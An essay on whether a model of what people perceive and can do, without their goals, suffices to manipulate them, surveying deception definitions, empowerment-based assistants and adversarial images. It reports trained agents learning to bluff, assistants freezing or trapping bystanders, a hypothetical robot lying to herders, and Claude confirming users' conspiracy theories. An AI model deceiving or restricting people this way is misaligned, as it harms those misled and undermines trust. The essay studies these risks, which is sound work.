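# Whether a model of human perception and action is enough to manipulate people

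## What the question asks, and what each kind of knowledge about a person allows

Manipulation is influence that works through a person's false beliefs, or through quirks in how they notice things and make decisions, rather than through honest reasons or open force. One view is that a manipulator has to know what the person wants, because people act on their wants. The rival view is that a manipulator needs to know only what the person can see, what they will conclude from it and what they are able to do.

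Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, have proposed assistants that model what people can do but not what they prefer. Supporters regard a model of abilities as weaker than a model of preferences, and harder to exploit. How much protection this gives depends on how much one can influence people without knowing their preferences.

### Five things a host might know about a guest

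A guest arrives at a party in a house they have never visited. The hall has two doors, and the host wants the guest to take the left one. The host could have up to five kinds of model of the guest, where a model is knowledge that supports predictions.

- An *observation model* is an account of what a person can see, hear or read in a given situation. The guest can see two doors and a paper sign, can hear music through the left-hand wall, and cannot see into either room.
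- An *inference model* is an account of how a person turns observations into beliefs. The guest will take the music to mean that the dancing is on the left.
- A *capability model* is an account of which actions are open to a person and what those actions would bring about. The guest can open either door; the left one leads to the kitchen and the right one to the garden.
- A *response model* is a prediction of which action a person will take after a given history. People usually build one from records of behaviour: the host has watched a hundred guests come in, and ninety of them followed the sign.
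- A *goal model* is an account of which outcomes a person values and how much. The guest is hungry, say, and does not care for dancing.

A *perception-and-action model* combines observation, inference and capability models, with no goal model. The name is ambiguous in a way that matters a great deal later. A model of someone's "action" could cover what they can do (a capability model) or what they will do (a response model). A host who knows only that both doors open can't tell which one the guest will choose, but could predict it well from the tally of a hundred guests, even without knowing what lies behind the doors.

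### Deception, steering, restriction and manipulation

Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself, and it can be done without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of an unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring. She may well mislead people, but on the traditional definition she cannot be lying because she states nothing. A person can also deceive by saying something true. For example, when Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, she truthfully answers that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him last night.

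"Intentionally" and "belief" are awkward words to apply to software. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defined both by behaviour alone, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends an outcome if, roughly, some other policy would have been just as good for it had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. One agent deceives another about a proposition when it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

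The paper's example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A target sees this move, then attacks or holds off, and scores a point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 1 if it retreats, because it is attacked, and 2 if it defends. The target has no reason to change its rule, because it sees every signaller defend and nine in ten of them are strong. When the signaller is weak, the target holds off, just as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so by the definition it has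 a false belief.

This account of belief depends on the target's goal. The target counts as believing that the signaller is strong only because it would attack a weak one, and it would attack a weak one because it gains by doing so. Under this definition, the same bluff would produce no belief, true or false, in a pacifist that never attacks. Anyone who checks for deception this way therefore has to know how the target would respond to other observations, and in the war game those responses come from the target's payoffs.

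It does not follow that the deceiver has to know the payoffs. Sahbane and colleagues fixed the target's policy in advance and trained the signaller by having it play repeated games against that policy. With no safeguard in place, the signaller learned to bluff. It needed the target to respond in a regular way, and nothing in the set-up required it to represent why. (These are toy games with a single move each, so they show that the thing is possible and not much more.)

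Some writers drop the condition about what the deceiver believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites the philosopher Carson for a broader view, that causing or maintaining a false belief can be enough. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines deception as manipulating someone by inducing false beliefs, and allows the term to cover a language model's accidental fabrications. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) prefers Park and colleagues' definition, the systematic production of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, because it avoids assumptions about what a model believes. These definitions are sensible for measuring harm, but less useful for working out what a deceiver must know, because a system that misleads someone by accident has used no knowledge of them.

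Telling accident from design is hard in practice. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran guessing games and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models sometimes produced deceptive-looking output without the mechanism one would have guessed. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what information the recipient has can affect a model's preference for deceiving. One would expect this dependence from a system with something like an observation model, though Shkolnikov warns that even a real deceptive mechanism does not establish that the model has agency in the deception.

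Steering means making a person more likely to take the action the influencer has chosen. Restriction means changing what a person does by removing options, without changing their beliefs or reasons. Manipulation covers deception and steering that exploits how a person perceives or decides, but not giving honest reasons or openly restricting options.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation, and the one used here overlaps with several of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and groups most theories into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. An influential proposal by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defines it as hidden influence, which fits misdirection well but fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because people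 notice those. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery view as the most influential, but rejects it. On that view, the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. If the trickery view is right, an influencer can manipulate someone by working on beliefs alone, and need not consider what the target wants until the influencer cares what the target does next.

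The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation opens with a list of tactics Irving might use to get Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. These tactics require quite different knowledge. Irving must know what Tonya fears about Y to heighten that fear, and his threat to withdraw his friendship works only if she values it. Both tactics require part of a goal model. But he could also make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his advice, and then advise whatever he likes. The entry also discusses a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, when "10% fatality rate" would be just as accurate. Some evidence suggests that more patients accept the operation when they hear the survival figure. The surgeon has said nothing false, and needs to know how people respond to wording but very little about this patient's hopes beyond staying alive.

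### Two claims, and two doors

People often confuse two claims. The *sufficiency claim* is that a perception-and-action model is enough to manipulate people. The *weaker-model claim* is that a capability model is weaker and less exploitable than a goal model. Both could be true, because some manipulation may require no knowledge of goals even if that knowledge makes much more manipulation possible. The claims also concern different models. The weaker-model claim is about capability alone, and a system that only has information about which doors open has none about what the guest sees or believes. A successful trick that relied on the guest's eyesight is therefore evidence for the sufficiency claim but has little bearing on the weaker-model claim.

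Suppose the guest at the party has to go through one of the two doors and would pick at random if the host did nothing. The host can make the guest falsely believe that a dog is behind the left door, or that one is behind the right door. With probability p the guest wants to meet a dog, and otherwise the guest wants to avoid one.

If the host puts the imaginary dog on the left, the guest goes left if they like dogs, which has probability p. If the host puts it on the right, the guest goes left if they dislike dogs, which has probability 1 − p. The better lie therefore works with probability max(p, 1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, no better than leaving the guest alone, and 95% when p is 0.95. A host who knew this guest's taste would always choose the lie that works, so knowing it raises the chance of success by min(p, 1 − p). The gain is 50 percentage points when guests split evenly and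 5 when 95% of them feel the same way.

To pick the better of the two lies, the host has to know whether p is above or below one half. That is a fact about what guests want, so the host needs a goal model of guests as a group, even if not of the individual guest. A host who has no idea what p is can toss a coin between the two lies, which gives 50% whatever p is. No other way of choosing between them guarantees more.

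| What the host knows | What the host does | Guest goes left, p = 0.5 | Guest goes left, p = 0.95 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and action only | Tosses a coin between the two lies | 50% | 50% | Deception without steering |
| The same, and the value of p | Tells the better lie | 50% | 95% | Deception; steering only at p = 0.95 |
| The same, and this guest's taste | Tells the lie that fits | 100% | 100% | Deception and steering |
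| Which doors open | Locks the right door | 100% | 100% | Restriction |
| That 90% of guests follow a sign | Hangs a sign on the left door | 90% | 90% | Steering |

In the top row, the deception succeeds, since the guest now believes in a dog that does not exist, but the steering fails completely. So if "action" means only what the guest can do, the sufficiency claim holds for planting a false belief but not, with these two lies, for getting the guest through the chosen door. The gap nearly closes when p is close to 1 or 0. This matters in real examples, because an influencer who seems to know nothing of a person's goals may be relying on a goal that almost everybody shares.

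Locking the right door works whatever the guest wants, so the host needs only a capability model to do it. Doing so openly is not manipulation, but the host still gets everything they wanted. This counts against reading "weaker" in the weaker-model claim to mean that a capability model gives little power over people.

In the sign example, a host with the tally gets 90% without inferring any goal. On the wide reading, which counts a response model as part of knowing a person's actions, the sufficiency claim is very hard to deny, because anyone who can predict what a person will do after each possible signal can send the one with the best predicted result. Whether the sign is manipulation depends on why it works. A true sign to the food gives a hungry guest an honest reason to follow it, but a bare arrow hung to exploit people's habit of following arrows does not. The tally seems to reflect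 goals already, since guests presumably follow signs because signs usually lead where they want to go. If the next hundred guests have different aims, the 90% could collapse without warning, which limits how far the host can trust the number. But the tally's dependence on goals does not show that the host has a goal model, since the host could not say what any one of those guests wanted.

The example understates what the host could do, because it allows only lies about a dog. If the host could make the guest believe "the thing you are looking for is on the left", the guest would go left at any value of p, even though the host would still not know what the thing was. That lie works only if the guest trusts the host, which is perhaps why Irving's attack on Tonya's judgment is one of the more worrying tactics on the list. How well an influencer can do without knowing a person's goals therefore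 depends on which false beliefs it can cause. Game theorists have studied the general problem of a sender who does not know what the receiver wants.

### Where the question arose

Both claims draw on *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Kumar and Garrabrant, who were then affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches AI risk. They asked for more work on ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of what people can do) without any model of human approval, behaviour or thinking. One reason was manipulation, since "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They wrote that a good psychological model would let a system infer what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to different behaviour. An inference model would cover the mistakes, an observation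 model most of the oversights, and a response model the responses, but the list does not include what people want.

They also worried about how people would check a system's work. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people inspect the plan. If the AGI has no model of people, a plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan. If it has learned what people approve of, the plan may suit the inspectors better than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not entirely remove the problem. Inspectors send the system back for debugging when a plan looks flawed, so over many versions they select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its inspectors, but a plan can still mislead people even if the system that drew it up has none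 of the five models.

The post's discussion of preferences bears on the weaker-model claim. Kumar and Garrabrant want a first AGI to carry little information about human preferences, because errors that depend on them seem more dangerous than other errors. For example, a bug that reverses the sign of an objective is much worse if the objective was human welfare than if it was solving puzzles. And if a system aims to satisfy people's values, outsiders can gain from threatening those values. One reply to the post was that this argument works against alignment itself, since threats through an AI system are a danger only if the system pursues what its users care about, which most people would want it to do. The reply has force, but it concerns systems that pursue the goals they model, whereas an influencer can know exactly what someone wants without aiming to provide it.

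Another reader found the talk of closeness in design space close to magical thinking. Suppose a police data scientist wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can spend their time on those. Surely nobody should object that the statistical model is too close to one that plans the perfect crime. The example shows that a model does nothing to anyone without an aim and a means of acting on it. But a burglar would find the same predictions useful. The example doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which is about what knowledge would be enough for someone who was trying to manipulate people.

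Garrabrant had moved to a different argument by the time of his conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He explained that "close" mainly meant hard for an overseer to tell apart. He thought people might, with enough work, learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models humans legitimately from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that overseers could cope. He thought the amount of human modelling depends mostly on the task, so a physics system would do little of it and a marketing system a lot. He came to accept, though, that supervising how a system reasons, and not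 only its results, puts more information about people into it. If Garrabrant is right, leaving out preferences while keeping perception and ability would not help the overseer much, because a system that works out what a person will notice and conclude from it has to do most of the same thinking whether the aim is to inform the person or to fool them.

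## Assistants that model what people can do but not what they want

Several research groups have tried to build assistants that help people without working out what they want. Most of these assistants aim to increase a person's empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. Calculating it requires a model of what the person can do but not of what they want, so these assistants are the natural place to look for evidence on the weaker-model claim.

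### Empowerment in bits

Suppose the world is in state s, a person takes a sequence of actions A, and the world ends up in state S′. The person's empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first H is an onlooker's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The difference, I, is the mutual information between the actions and the later state. Its value depends on p(A), the probability of each sequence of actions. Empowerment is the largest value of I that any choice of p(A) can give.

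Suppose a person can reach four spots in a room in the time allowed, and their actions always work. An onlooker who knows the actions knows where the person will end up, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all four spots are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an assistant opens a door and the person can then reach eight spots, empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, without the assistant guessing where the person is going.

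The second term matters when actions are unreliable. If the floor is so slippery that the person lands on one of the eight spots at random whatever they do, both terms are 3 bits, so empowerment is zero even though eight outcomes are possible.

The formula also does not depend on how the person is likely to act. The distribution p(A) is used only to score the situation, so the ability to go through the door counts in full even for someone who has never done so. Empowerment in its original form therefore needs no response model either.

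### What the assistants did

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces its method with an example in which a robot controls four doors, A to D, and a person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal wrongly guesses B, while a robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't increase it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

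Du and colleagues then tested the idea on a grid where a simulated person walked towards a goal and heavy blocks got in the way. The assistant could move the blocks and see everything except the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The rival assistants kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each as the person moved. The researchers ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps.

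| Assistant | Success, person trapped in a corner (mean steps) | Success, person trapped in the centre (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

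Goal inference was quickest when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, though the step counts leave out failed trials. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more and both stayed stuck. An assistant trying to increase empowerment would have moved the block, so in this setting a wrong goal model did more harm than having none.

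Calculating empowerment is slow in a continuous world, so Du and colleagues used a faster proxy for their study with real people. From each position, their program simulates ten random runs and takes the variance of their end points. The proxy has no equivalent of the formula's second term, so it can't separate control from chance and would give the slippery floor a high score. That probably matters less in a game with fairly predictable physics.

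The game was Lunar Lander, in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus copilot and 17% with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They reported more control with it too, but that difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the lander but somewhat reduced their control of its left and right thrusters.

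The user study is weaker evidence for goal-free assistance than it looks, because both copilots were rewarded for landing at the right site. Neither could see where the site was, but both kept the player's last 20 actions in memory. Du and colleagues note that such training pushes a copilot to infer the goal implicitly from the player's input. The study therefore shows that an empowerment bonus improves an assistant that is already learning, with difficulty, to serve a goal.

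Random simulation does not scale to complicated worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with neural networks that learn from the interaction between person and assistant. One network estimates how much more likely than usual a later state is, given the current situation and the person's latest action. Another estimates the same thing without the action. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the factor by which the action changed the later state's probability, and the logarithm of that factor is the action's contribution. For example, if a cook's turn towards the stove doubles the probability that the cook will soon be standing at it, the turn contributes one bit when the cook gets there. The average contribution is the mutual information between action and later state, which the assistant learns by trial and error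 to make large.

On Du's grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du's but learned more slowly. With more blocks (up to ten), it did much better, while Du's did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen their assistant scored 91.3, against 69.3 for random behaviour, 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the partner's reward, and 5.1 for Du's method. Its lead was smaller in two other layouts, with 72.0 against 60.3 for the best rival in one and 8.4 against 6.0 in a ring-shaped kitchen. In one episode in the ring, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. No real people took part in these tests. The reward-inference assistant did worse than random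 behaviour in the cramped kitchen, so beating it there is little evidence of how empowerment would compare with goal inference done well.

Myers and colleagues also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, √E ≤ (β/e)·J, where E is the person's empowerment, J is the average reward the person achieves, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. High empowerment therefore guarantees some reward on average. However, the proof assumes that the rewards people might be pursuing are spread evenly over all the states of the world. This is an assumption about what the population wants, rather than what any one person wants. The host with two lies about a dog needed the same sort of fact. If most people care about a few states and are indifferent to the rest, the guarantee no longer applies.

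*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its assistant completes text that is easy to predict and leaves the design decisions to the person. It learns from existing records of human work where to stop.

### The case for leaving goals out

Heitzig and Potham (2025) recount in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that Salge and Polani discussed empowerment in 2017 as an objective for machines that deal with a single human. Heitzig and Potham don't try to learn anyone's goals because people's preferences change, their behaviour doesn't determine what those preferences are, and a system that has no model of a person's goals can't act on a mistaken one.

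*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes the boldest version of the case: "Safe AI does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values." Cannell argues that it only needs to empower us, because of instrumental convergence, the idea that nearly all long-term goals require the same means, such as health, wealth and knowledge. If that is right, an AI that secures these means for people will serve them whatever their goals are. He adds that the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over time, so an AI that got them wrong, or fixed them in place, could do great harm.

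These are mostly arguments about a helper that makes mistakes, and Du's blocked goals are a small demonstration of the problem. Exploitation is different because someone uses the model against the person it describes, and none of the experiments above tested for that. Cannell expects that his AI may need to model human thinking and values in some detail to predict people, and says only that it can disregard differences between individuals when making long-term plans. Such an AI would have a goal model, whatever its objective was.

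Commenters doubted that Cannell's objective itself was safe. One objection was that an AI that wants you to be powerful would want you to accumulate resources and never spend them. Another commenter compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to give the person on Tuesday with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry. Both increase the person's long-run power, and the commenter could not see how the formula would distinguish them. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth itself, and that learned human values could cover the short term. But he had already written that using "clever words to influence humans" towards greater empowerment seemed like an easy option. It would be much more reassuring if the objective counted brainwashing as a loss, but his reply only gives a reason why the AI might not bother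 with it.

### The same scale, read downwards

Myers and colleagues observe that it would be trivial to change the sign of their objective, so that the "assistant" minimises a person's empowerment. They imagine someone using it to handicap political opponents. In the room with the door, a minimiser shuts the door, which reduces the person's empowerment from 3 bits back to 2. If it can pin them to a single spot, their empowerment falls to zero. The minimiser needs the same capability model as the helper. Kumar and Garrabrant's point that a sign error does little harm in a puzzle-solving system does not apply to empowerment, because any measure of how much people can do is lowest when they are captive.

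Knowing the person's goal would still help a captor. Suppose there are eight exits, the captor can lock only one, and the person is equally likely to want any of them. A captor who doesn't know the goal stops the person one time in eight, while one who knows it stops them every time. Without knowing the goal, the captor can be sure of success only by locking all eight exits, which costs more and is much easier to notice. A capability model therefore gives less leverage than a goal model when the means of restriction are scarce. This supports the weaker-model claim, though the weaker model gives no protection against a captor who can lock all eight exits.

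A robot that maximises a person's empowerment, rather than minimising it, can also leave them helpless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that has to choose between two arrangements, each lasting three steps. In the first, the person can play with a board of seven switches, but all four things they might want are out of reach. At each step they can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the switches don't work, but the person can get any one of the four things for certain. This allows only 13 histories (each goal reached at the first, second or third step, or none reached), or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole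 histories, but counting only end states would lead to the same choice, with 6 bits for the first arrangement and 2.3 for the second.

This example was designed to make empowerment fail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was something a person might want, which ruled out useless switches. They ranked situations in these environments by empowerment and by a score that depends on how often people attain their goals. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Empowerment is therefore a fair guide to what people can attain in ordinary cases, but a poor one where people have plenty of influence over things nobody cares about.

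### A false map

Now suppose that every door is open and the person can reach all eight rooms, but the assistant has given them a map on which every room has the wrong name. Each sequence of actions still ends in the same room as before, so the person's empowerment is still 3 bits. But if they follow the map to the library, they arrive in the boiler room, and whichever room they want, their first trip will end in the wrong one.

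The score doesn't change because the formula describes the person only by which actions are open to them and what those actions bring about, and leaves out their beliefs. It also takes the maximum over all possible ways of acting, including routes that only someone with a correct map would choose. For the same reason, the assistant's score doesn't rise when it corrects a wrong map or alters a display so that a user comes to believe something true.

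Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about controls. They compare an interface that delivers what the person intended 90% of the time with one whose two options are swapped, so that it never does. They score each by how much an onlooker could learn about the person's goal from the outcome, and both get 0.9 bits. A false map has the same effect as swapped controls, since in both cases a person who wants one thing does what leads to another. To detect the problem, a measure has to depend on whether people get what they were trying to get, not just on whether different goals lead to different outcomes.

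Measuring a person's influence over what they later perceive is one possible fix, but it would reward convincing displays. Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment this way, as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensory input. Cannell points out that a mirror scores very highly on this measure, as does a computer command that merely echoes whatever one types. A rich enough simulation would also count as giving a person great power, even if nothing outside the room responded. He prefers to measure influence over the state of the world, which removes the reward for a convincing display but also leaves the person's perception out of the calculation.

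A capability model does not help an assistant plan this deception either, because it cannot be used to predict whether the person will see the map or trust it. The weaker-model claim is therefore right that an assistant can use a model of capability alone to restrict people, but not to deceive them deliberately.

The danger comes from combining an empowerment objective with knowledge of people that the system has for other reasons. Cannell expects any advanced AI to have such knowledge. The objective doesn't penalise lying, and sometimes rewards it. If a person is sitting in a dead-end room, for example, falsely shouting "fire" will send them into a hall with many exits, which increases their empowerment. To do this, the system needs to know how people respond to a shout of "fire" and that almost everybody wants to avoid burning.

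### Goals that come in through behaviour

The method of Myers and colleagues would detect some lies that the original formula does not. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the person that all the doors are locked, and the person stays put. The person could still leave, so the formula still gives 3 bits. But Myers's estimate depends on what the person actually does, and the actions of someone who never moves carry no information about the future, so the estimate falls to zero. The method would not detect the shuffled map, at least until the person noticed the mistakes, because someone with a wrong map moves around just as much as someone with a right one.

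The method of Myers and colleagues is sensitive to the first lie because it learns from behaviour, which carries information about goals. They write that their objective helps a person reach "the desired states, not all states", and that the features it learns reflect which states the person is likely to want. If two cooks have the same skills and the same kitchen, but one makes only soup and the other only salad, the original formula gives them the same score, while Myers's method gives them different ones. Its assistant would probably learn to keep the way to the stove clear for the first cook and the way to the chopping board clear for the second.

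Their claim to do without a model of the person's reward is still accurate, since nothing in the system represents how much either cook values soup. But the system does contain a capability model mixed with something very close to a response model. Anyone with access to it could work out where each cook usually heads, and other researchers have recovered goals from records of this kind. Ellis and colleagues' assistant, which completes predictable text, also has to predict what its user would have written. The Lunar Lander copilots had a memory of 20 actions and a reward for landing in the right place. Du's grid is therefore the only experiment described so far in which the assistant had only a capability model, and the person on that grid was simulated.

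If useful assistants of this kind tend to learn from behaviour, as the results with more blocks suggest, then the weaker-model argument that they are safe because they know nothing about anyone's goals applies mainly to versions that don't work very well. However, Myers's method differs from Du's both in what it learns from and in how it estimates empowerment, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

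### Help for one person at another's expense

An assistant that makes its user more powerful may take power from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens to a bystander who shares a small grid with the user. Both walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. The assistant learns to serve the user and has no information about what the bystander wants. Yang and colleagues compared assistants that raise the user's empowerment with assistants that infer the user's goal, using 100 generated layouts for each level of ability. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment over the whole episode than if the assistant had acted at random.

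| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives did not differ significantly in the first two rows. With more capable assistants, the objective that leaves goals out did much better. An assistant that models its user's goal seems to treat the bystander as an obstacle, and freezes them whenever they come near. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant rarely does this because its calculation assumes the bystander will move at random, and so already allows for them getting in the way. If so, its better result is partly due to the simplified bystander model as well as to the missing goal model.

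The 27% figure may also make the empowerment assistant look somewhat better than it is. An assistant that acts at random presumably freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes it an easier standard to beat in the last row than in the others. Still, 27% is not a low rate of harm for a system that has nothing to gain from it. In some layouts, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

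In these cases, the assistant restricts what people can do without acting on anyone's beliefs. Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. It would also require the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard outside a grid.

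### Measures that include beliefs and values

Heitzig and Potham (2025) replace empowerment with a measure of how many goals a person could attain, given what they know and how well they reason. For each goal g that someone might have, the robot predicts how the person would act if they wanted g, then works out the probability V(g) that acting that way would succeed. The person's power, in bits, is

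W = log₂ Σ V(g)², with the sum running over all possible goals.

Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, as before. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so two certain goals give log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

A false map does lower this measure. If the map misnames four of the eight rooms, a person on a single trip can reach the four correctly named rooms but will miss the other four. W falls from 3 bits to 2, while empowerment stays at 3. The two measures differ because the robot keeps two estimates for each goal: the person's own estimate of their chances, which guides what they do, and the robot's estimate of what will really happen when they do it.

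*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a later version of the theory, works out how such a robot would behave in some simple situations. An ordinary empowerment maximiser offers people as many options as possible, but this robot stops adding options when people start to pick the wrong ones by mistake, at about six options for one plausible level of human error. If the person gives a mistaken order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, the robot asks for confirmation once before acting. It also makes binding promises about its own conduct so that people can plan around them, which a robot that does not model beliefs has no reason to do. These results are theoretical and have not yet been tested with human subjects.

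The improvement depends on a much richer model of the person. The robot still does not infer what anyone wants, but it needs a model of what people believe, what habits they have, and how they would act for each goal they might hold. That is enough to plan some deceptions. The robot could predict how a person would respond to a lie under each possible goal, and pick one that sends them left in every case, such as "the thing you are looking for is on the left".

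Heitzig and Potham recognise part of this problem. They write that the robot might choose to give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them worse off. For example, it might convince each of several herders that the others will punish overgrazing when none of them would. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. But they also say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power overall. Their measure counts a lie as a loss only if it makes people less able to get things, so it does not count the herders' deception as a loss. The proposed penalty would apply to that deception, but not to a helpful lie about a map or a fire.

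*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) treats false belief as a harm in itself. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A person can be disempowered in this sense without losing any ability. In one example, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates their position and they send it, they have been disempowered, although they could have written their own comment at any point.

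Sharma and colleagues applied the definition to 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. The most common severe problem was that a conversation could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed, and acted on them. Others sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

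For most conversations, though, they could rate only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they went on to do. Two of the three parts of the definition require that knowledge, which designers of empowerment-based assistants try to do without. Asking users whether they are satisfied is a poor substitute for it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

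## Images and displays altered to change what people perceive

Vision researchers have used artificial neural networks to calculate changes to pictures that shift people's judgements. Such a network names the object in a photograph but has no information about what anyone wants or can do. It covers only the step from a picture to a belief about what is in it, so it is an observation model with a small piece of an inference model attached. This is almost the reverse of the simplest empowerment assistants, which modelled what people can do but not what they see.

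### Changes too small to notice

A network of this kind takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives out a probability for each of its categories. Suppose someone wants it to mistake a photograph of an omelette for a cat. For each pixel, they can calculate whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "cat". They nudge every pixel in the helpful direction, then recalculate and repeat:

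X ← clip(X + α · sign(∇ log P(cat | X)))

X is the image, α is the size of a nudge, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction to nudge each pixel. "Clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Each nudge is tiny, but a small colour image has about 200,000 values, and the effects add up. The network can become confident that the image shows a cat, while a person sees an omelette with a little noise. Researchers call these images adversarial, and most assumed that people were immune to them.

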